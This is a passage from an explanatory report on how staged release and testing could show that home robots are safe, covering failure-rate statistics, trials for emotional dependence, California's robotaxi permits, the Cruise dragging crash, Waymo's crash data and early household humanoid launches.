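A stage is worth running only if it would probably reveal the failures that matter. For accidents, a short calculation shows how many hours of use that takes. Emotional dependence needs a different kind of trial because it may take months to form, no matter how many robots are in use.

### What a clean record proves

The 3/*N* rule for days of use without an injury also works for hours. After *n* hours without a serious failure, testers can be 95% confident that the true hourly rate of serious failures is below about 3/*n*. If *p* is the chance of a serious failure in any one hour, the chance of *n* safe hours in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the exact limit is the value of *p* that makes this equal 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For 99% confidence, the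 3 becomes 4.6.

To show that its robots have fewer than one serious failure per 100,000 hours, a maker needs about 300,000 hours of operation without one. That limit isn't especially strict. At that rate, a robot running ten hours a day would have a serious failure about once in 27 years, but a fleet of 100,000 would have about ten a day.

The table shows how quickly releases of different sizes would reach 300,000 hours if each robot runs ten hours a day. The last column applies if the robot is ten times worse than the limit and the maker needs a week to notice and stop.

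| Robots | Days to reach 300,000 hours | Serious failures in the first week, at one per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 600 | 0.35 |
| 500 | 60 | 3.5 |
| 5,000 | 6 | 35 |

Small stages are safe because they involve few hours of use, but for the same reason they provide little evidence about rare failures. Adding robots in steps shortens the test. If 50 robots ran for 60 days without a serious failure, that would show a rate below one per 10,000 hours, and 500 robots could then finish the test in another 60 days. The whole test would take 120 days, instead of the 600 needed with only 50 robots. But if the true rate were just under one per 10,000 hours, the 500 robots would have a serious failure about every other day until the maker stopped the test.

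Even fairly good robots can easily fail the test. A robot with a true rate of exactly one failure per 100,000 hours would have a 5% chance of completing 300,000 hours without one. To have an 80% chance, its failure rate would need to be about one-thirteenth of the limit. If one serious failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 474,000 hours, so the company has a strong reason to argue that the failure wasn't serious.

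All this assumes that every hour is alike, which is a poor assumption for homes. Suppose 1% of homes have some feature that makes the robot dangerous, such as a glass door at the foot of the stairs. A trial in 50 homes would have a 60% chance of including none of them, even if it lasted for years, so a trial needs many homes as well as many hours. Rivière and Denain warn against assuming that a robot can cope with new surroundings unless a test has shown it, which few demonstrations do.

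Software updates cause a similar problem, because hours on an old version may be weak evidence about the new one. If a maker changed the robot's behaviour every week, 50 robots would run each version for a total of only 3,500 hours, enough to show a rate below about one failure per 1,200 hours.

*Nvidia-Backed Agility Robotics Goes Public at $2.5B in Humanoid Robot Milestone* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics counts more than 65,000 hours of real work by its Digit humanoids. Even if there were no serious failures in those hours, they would show only that the rate of serious failures is below about one per 22,000 hours, and only in warehouses and factories.

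### Harms that take months to form

Adding robots does not shorten a test for emotional dependence. If dependence takes five months to form, 5,000 robots could complete 300,000 hours of testing in six days without a single case, and the company could conclude that its robot was safe.

If fifty robots stayed in homes for a year, a few of their users might withdraw from their friends, but researchers could not tell whether the robots were the cause, because some people who live alone withdraw anyway. The trial therefore needs a comparison group without robots, and researchers should assign the robots at random. They also need to measure an outcome that can occur in both groups, such as losing touch with friends, because dependence on the robot can occur only in the group that has one.

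Suppose 2% of people without a robot lose touch with their friends within a year, and 5% of people with one do. Researchers would need about 590 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Giving a third group the same robot with its emotional display switched off would help show whether the display or the robot's presence caused the difference.

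A maker with more orders than robots could easily get a comparison group by drawing lots for delivery dates. It could then compare customers who already had a robot with those still waiting. The people waiting would have wanted the robot just as much, so the groups should be similar at the start. The comparison would end when the last customers received their robots, so it could not detect a harm that took longer to develop than the longest wait for delivery.

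Researchers would need to measure people before the robot is delivered and then several times afterward, for example at one, three, six and 12 months. A single measurement at the end can't show whether someone became lonely first and then used the robot more, or the other way round. Early results can also mislead. In one study of the Hyodol doll, the benefit had disappeared by six months. The large ChatGPT trial lasted only four weeks and had no comparison group without a chatbot.

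Researchers must keep following up with owners after taking the robot back. An owner who depends on a robot may seem content while she has it, and the harm may show only after she loses it. For adults who can consent, researchers could collect the robot on an agreed date and check on its owner one month and three months later. They should also keep in touch with people who drop out, since the trial is meant to find people who quit because the robot upset them or who refuse to give it back.

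Such a trial would take about 15 months, and the robot's AI model might be out of date before the trial ended. Freezing the software would make the result easier to interpret, but the result would describe a product the company no longer sold. It would probably be more useful to allow updates and study the robots as the company actually runs them, provided the company records each update and does not make the robot more affectionate during the trial.

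### Why companies cannot test-drive their way to safety

Driverless cars are the best real test of staged release, because a regulator has required stages and the cars have now driven far enough for researchers to measure the results. Before that was possible, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far the cars would have to drive in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research organisation RAND. Their benchmark was American human drivers in 2013, who had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The times in the table assume 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

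| What testers want to show, with 95% confidence | For deaths | For reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

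The first row uses the 3/*n* rule again. The mileage in the last row also gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. If the cars' death rate were only 5% lower than that of human drivers, demonstrating the difference would take 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show before release that self-driving cars were safe enough. They recommended adding simulations, tests of particular situations, and pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers would share the liability. They also wanted regulators to plan from the start for revising their rules as results came in. Their advice supports staged release, but staged release also makes the public part of the experiment.

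### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. Under its latest rules, from April 2026, a company must complete 50,000 miles with an ordinary car in each of the two testing phases, or 500,000 with a heavy truck (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). It must also prepare a safety case. If problems appear later, the DMV can limit the fleet's size, its speed, where it drives or the weather it drives in.

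Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's guide, adds that the safety case must cover at least 14 areas and that the DMV will assess its substance, with outside experts if necessary. Federal regulators, by contrast, have only encouraged companies to submit safety assessments, and companies have mostly sent general descriptions. In California, seven kinds of change, including a different level of automation or new days of operation, require a modified permit, with more mileage and paperwork.

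The mileage requirement is far too small to prove that a car is safe. Even 100,000 miles without an injury would show only that the injury rate is below one per 33,000 miles, while human drivers in Kalra and Paddock's data had about one reported injury per 1.3 million miles. The mileage can expose a plainly incompetent car, but the remaining evidence of safety has to come from the safety case. The DMV must then decide that the car poses no "unreasonable risk", a term that Covington notes the rules do not define.

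### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), held all three permits in 2023. On the evening of October 2, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and she fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath it. It travelled about 20 feet (six metres) at up to seven miles an hour, according to the California DMV's suspension order (2023). She survived with severe injuries.

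*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) traces the robotaxi's second movement to software that lost track of the pedestrian after the other vehicle hit her. The robotaxi did not detect that it was dragging her, although one of its cameras could see part of her legs. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* describes the pull-over as a manoeuvre meant to make the car safer. A household robot that knelt before switching off could make the same mistake if someone had fallen beneath it.

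Koopman argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by making the car wait for a remote worker's approval before moving again, or by keeping a safety driver in the car. The stage with a safety driver was therefore a safer option, and Cruise moved past it too early.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV's order, the video that Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention the second movement. The DMV learned of it from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment but left in place the permit for testing with a safety driver (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). This in effect sent the company back to the first stage.

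Cruise later commissioned an outside investigation. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) quotes the investigation's finding of poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. The contractors who assisted the cars remotely seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. A gate that relies on a company's own reports can therefore fail even when no one is hiding anything, because the people responsible for reporting may not yet know what happened.

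### Waymo's results

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, expanded under the same California permits. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) reports two collisions serious enough for a police report. That count is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.25 to 7 collisions per million miles, so the first million miles could not show how the cars compared with human drivers.

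By March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% lower |
| Airbag release in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% lower |

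Waymo chose the benchmarks, but it used crash reports that federal rules require and that other researchers can check. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, reported an earlier version of the comparison at 56.7 million miles. The human injury rate is much higher than Kalra and Paddock's, partly because it covers city streets without freeways and includes an estimate of crashes not reported to the police. That estimate is uncertain, and the comparison does not adjust for the time of day. Neither problem is likely to account for the 94% difference in serious crashes, for which Waymo did not add an estimate of unreported crashes.

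This is strong evidence that a driverless car can be released gradually and end up safer than the average human driver. It doesn't show that the permits made Waymo safe, since Cruise had received the same ones. The 220.6 million miles in the data are also too few to show how the cars compare with human drivers on deaths alone, because Kalra and Paddock's threshold is 275 million miles even with no deaths.

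No one can make the same comparison for every company. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American road-safety institute IIHS, explains that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. California's new rules require companies to report miles travelled, which should close part of this gap.

### What carries over to home robots

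California's order of stages, its power to send a company back a stage, and its rule that significant changes need new approval would all suit home robots well. Regulators could adapt its reporting of crashes and distance driven by asking robot makers to report injuries and hours of use. Makers would have to count hours under remote control separately, because those hours provide little evidence about the AI.

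Minor events could also give an early warning. Waymo's figures imply about 50 crashes with some injury for every crash with a serious one, so a difference in ordinary injuries became visible much sooner than a difference in serious injuries. For a home robot, spills, bumps and near falls could provide a similar warning. But minor events predict serious ones only if they have similar causes. Counting minor collisions would not have revealed that a Cruise car could lose track of a person underneath it.

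The benchmark is harder to copy. Police records show how often human drivers crash, but there is no similar record of how often people hurt each other while doing housework or helping a parent out of bed. It also isn't obvious what the robot should be compared with, because some owners would otherwise have a trained carer and others would have no help at all.

Safety results also vary by place, even for cars. Waymo's injury crash rate was 90% below the human rate in San Francisco but 62% below it in Los Angeles. Homes differ more than streets do, and their owners rearrange them. A company can take its own taxis off the road, but a household robot belongs to its buyer. Accidents in a private home may also leave no police report or independent witness.

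Above all, Waymo's millions of miles consist mostly of short trips by passengers with no reason to grow fond of the car, so we can't use its record to predict dependence.

### How companies have released home robots

1X has taken the most visible steps towards staged release with NEO, its soft-bodied humanoid for housework. 1X (2026) said in April that robots from its new California factory would go first to its laboratory and to "Internal Home Testing", then to customers later in the year. In May, heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that private customers would receive the first robots by the end of 2026.

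NEO will also start with limited abilities. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report from November 2026, says the first owners will get a robot that can do only basic tasks on its own, and that 1X has initially blocked all cooking. For an unfamiliar job, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot. Lights on the robot's head change colour while the employee is connected, and owners can mark rooms it must not enter.

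NEO's remote operator resembles a safety driver but offers much less protection. A safety driver watches the road for the whole trip and can take over within seconds. NEO's operator connects only when the owner has arranged a session, and the robot is supposed to work alone the rest of the time. The riskiest moment may be when the robot is doing a familiar chore and no one is watching.

Remote control can also make a robot look more capable than it is. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that NEO completed no task on its own during a day of testing by The Wall Street Journal in October 2025. With a person controlling it, the robot took more than a minute to fetch water from the fridge and almost fell while closing a dishwasher, according to SMARTmania. A remote operator also needs a backup on the robot. SlashGear mentions a Tesla robot that collapsed on camera after its operator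 apparently disconnected.

Figure began testing its Figure 03 in homes in late 2025, before general sale. Ingold reports that Unitree, by contrast, began shipping the R1, a humanoid suitable for homes, in 2025 for $4,900, and that anyone could order one and receive it within weeks.

Robots designed to show emotion are also reaching customers in small numbers at first, though the reason is limited production. Realbotix plans to deliver 225 tabletop and 25 full-size robots with silicone skin and lifelike facial expressions in the second half of 2027. UBTECH expects to deliver at most 2,000 of its U1 humanoids in 2026. Either group of customers could provide useful evidence about dependence if the company assessed them before delivery and followed up afterward. Without those assessments, a small production run only limits how many people a problem can affect.

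None of these makers appears to have published a gate, or rates of injuries or near misses from home trials. They may have both internally, and 1X's ban on cooking suggests it has judged some tasks too dangerous or unreliable for now. But buyers cannot tell what would make these companies slow down.

### Whether gates hold under commercial pressure

Cruise was under heavy pressure to grow. According to The Robot Report, GM lost $732 million on the company in the third quarter of 2023, and its chief executive had said that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. Koopman criticises Cruise for putting driverless deployment ahead of a more cautious approach, but these figures do not prove that money led it to remove its safety drivers too soon.

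Officials also disagreed about how fast robotaxis should spread. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision and reiterates call on CPUC* (2023) reports that the city had asked California's utilities commission to set safety requirements first and allow expansion in steps. The commission instead allowed expansion without limit. A company with two regulators may need to satisfy both, but the system still depends on a regulator being willing to refuse.

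The DMV did eventually order Cruise's driverless cars off public roads, despite the cost to GM, and would let them return only if Cruise showed that it had fixed the problems. California never restored the driverless permits, and GM gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024. But the DMV acted three weeks after the crash, and only after it learned from another agency what Cruise's video left out. Enforcement worked because Cruise needed a permit to operate and because the DMV had a source of information other than Cruise.

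A maker of home robots in the United States needs no equivalent permit. 1X says it sold its entire first year's production, more than 10,000 robots, within five days, although customers could reserve one with a refundable $200 deposit. If 10,000 robots each ran for four hours a day, they would pass 300,000 hours in about eight days. At a rate of one serious failure per 100,000 hours, a serious failure would occur every two or three days.

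1X also plans to have the capacity to build more than 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027. A 15-month trial of dependence that began with the first deliveries at the end of 2026 would finish in spring 2028. By then, the company would have paid for the larger factory and would need customers for its output, so acting on an unwelcome result would be much more expensive.

A regulator could tie the number of robots a company may sell to the results of each stage, as California can limit the size of a robotaxi fleet, but it would first need data on those results. Ingold proposes that companies report injuries, near misses and unexpected autonomous behaviour, and notes that American employers must already report a death at work within eight hours. It is unclear which agency would receive such reports for home robots.
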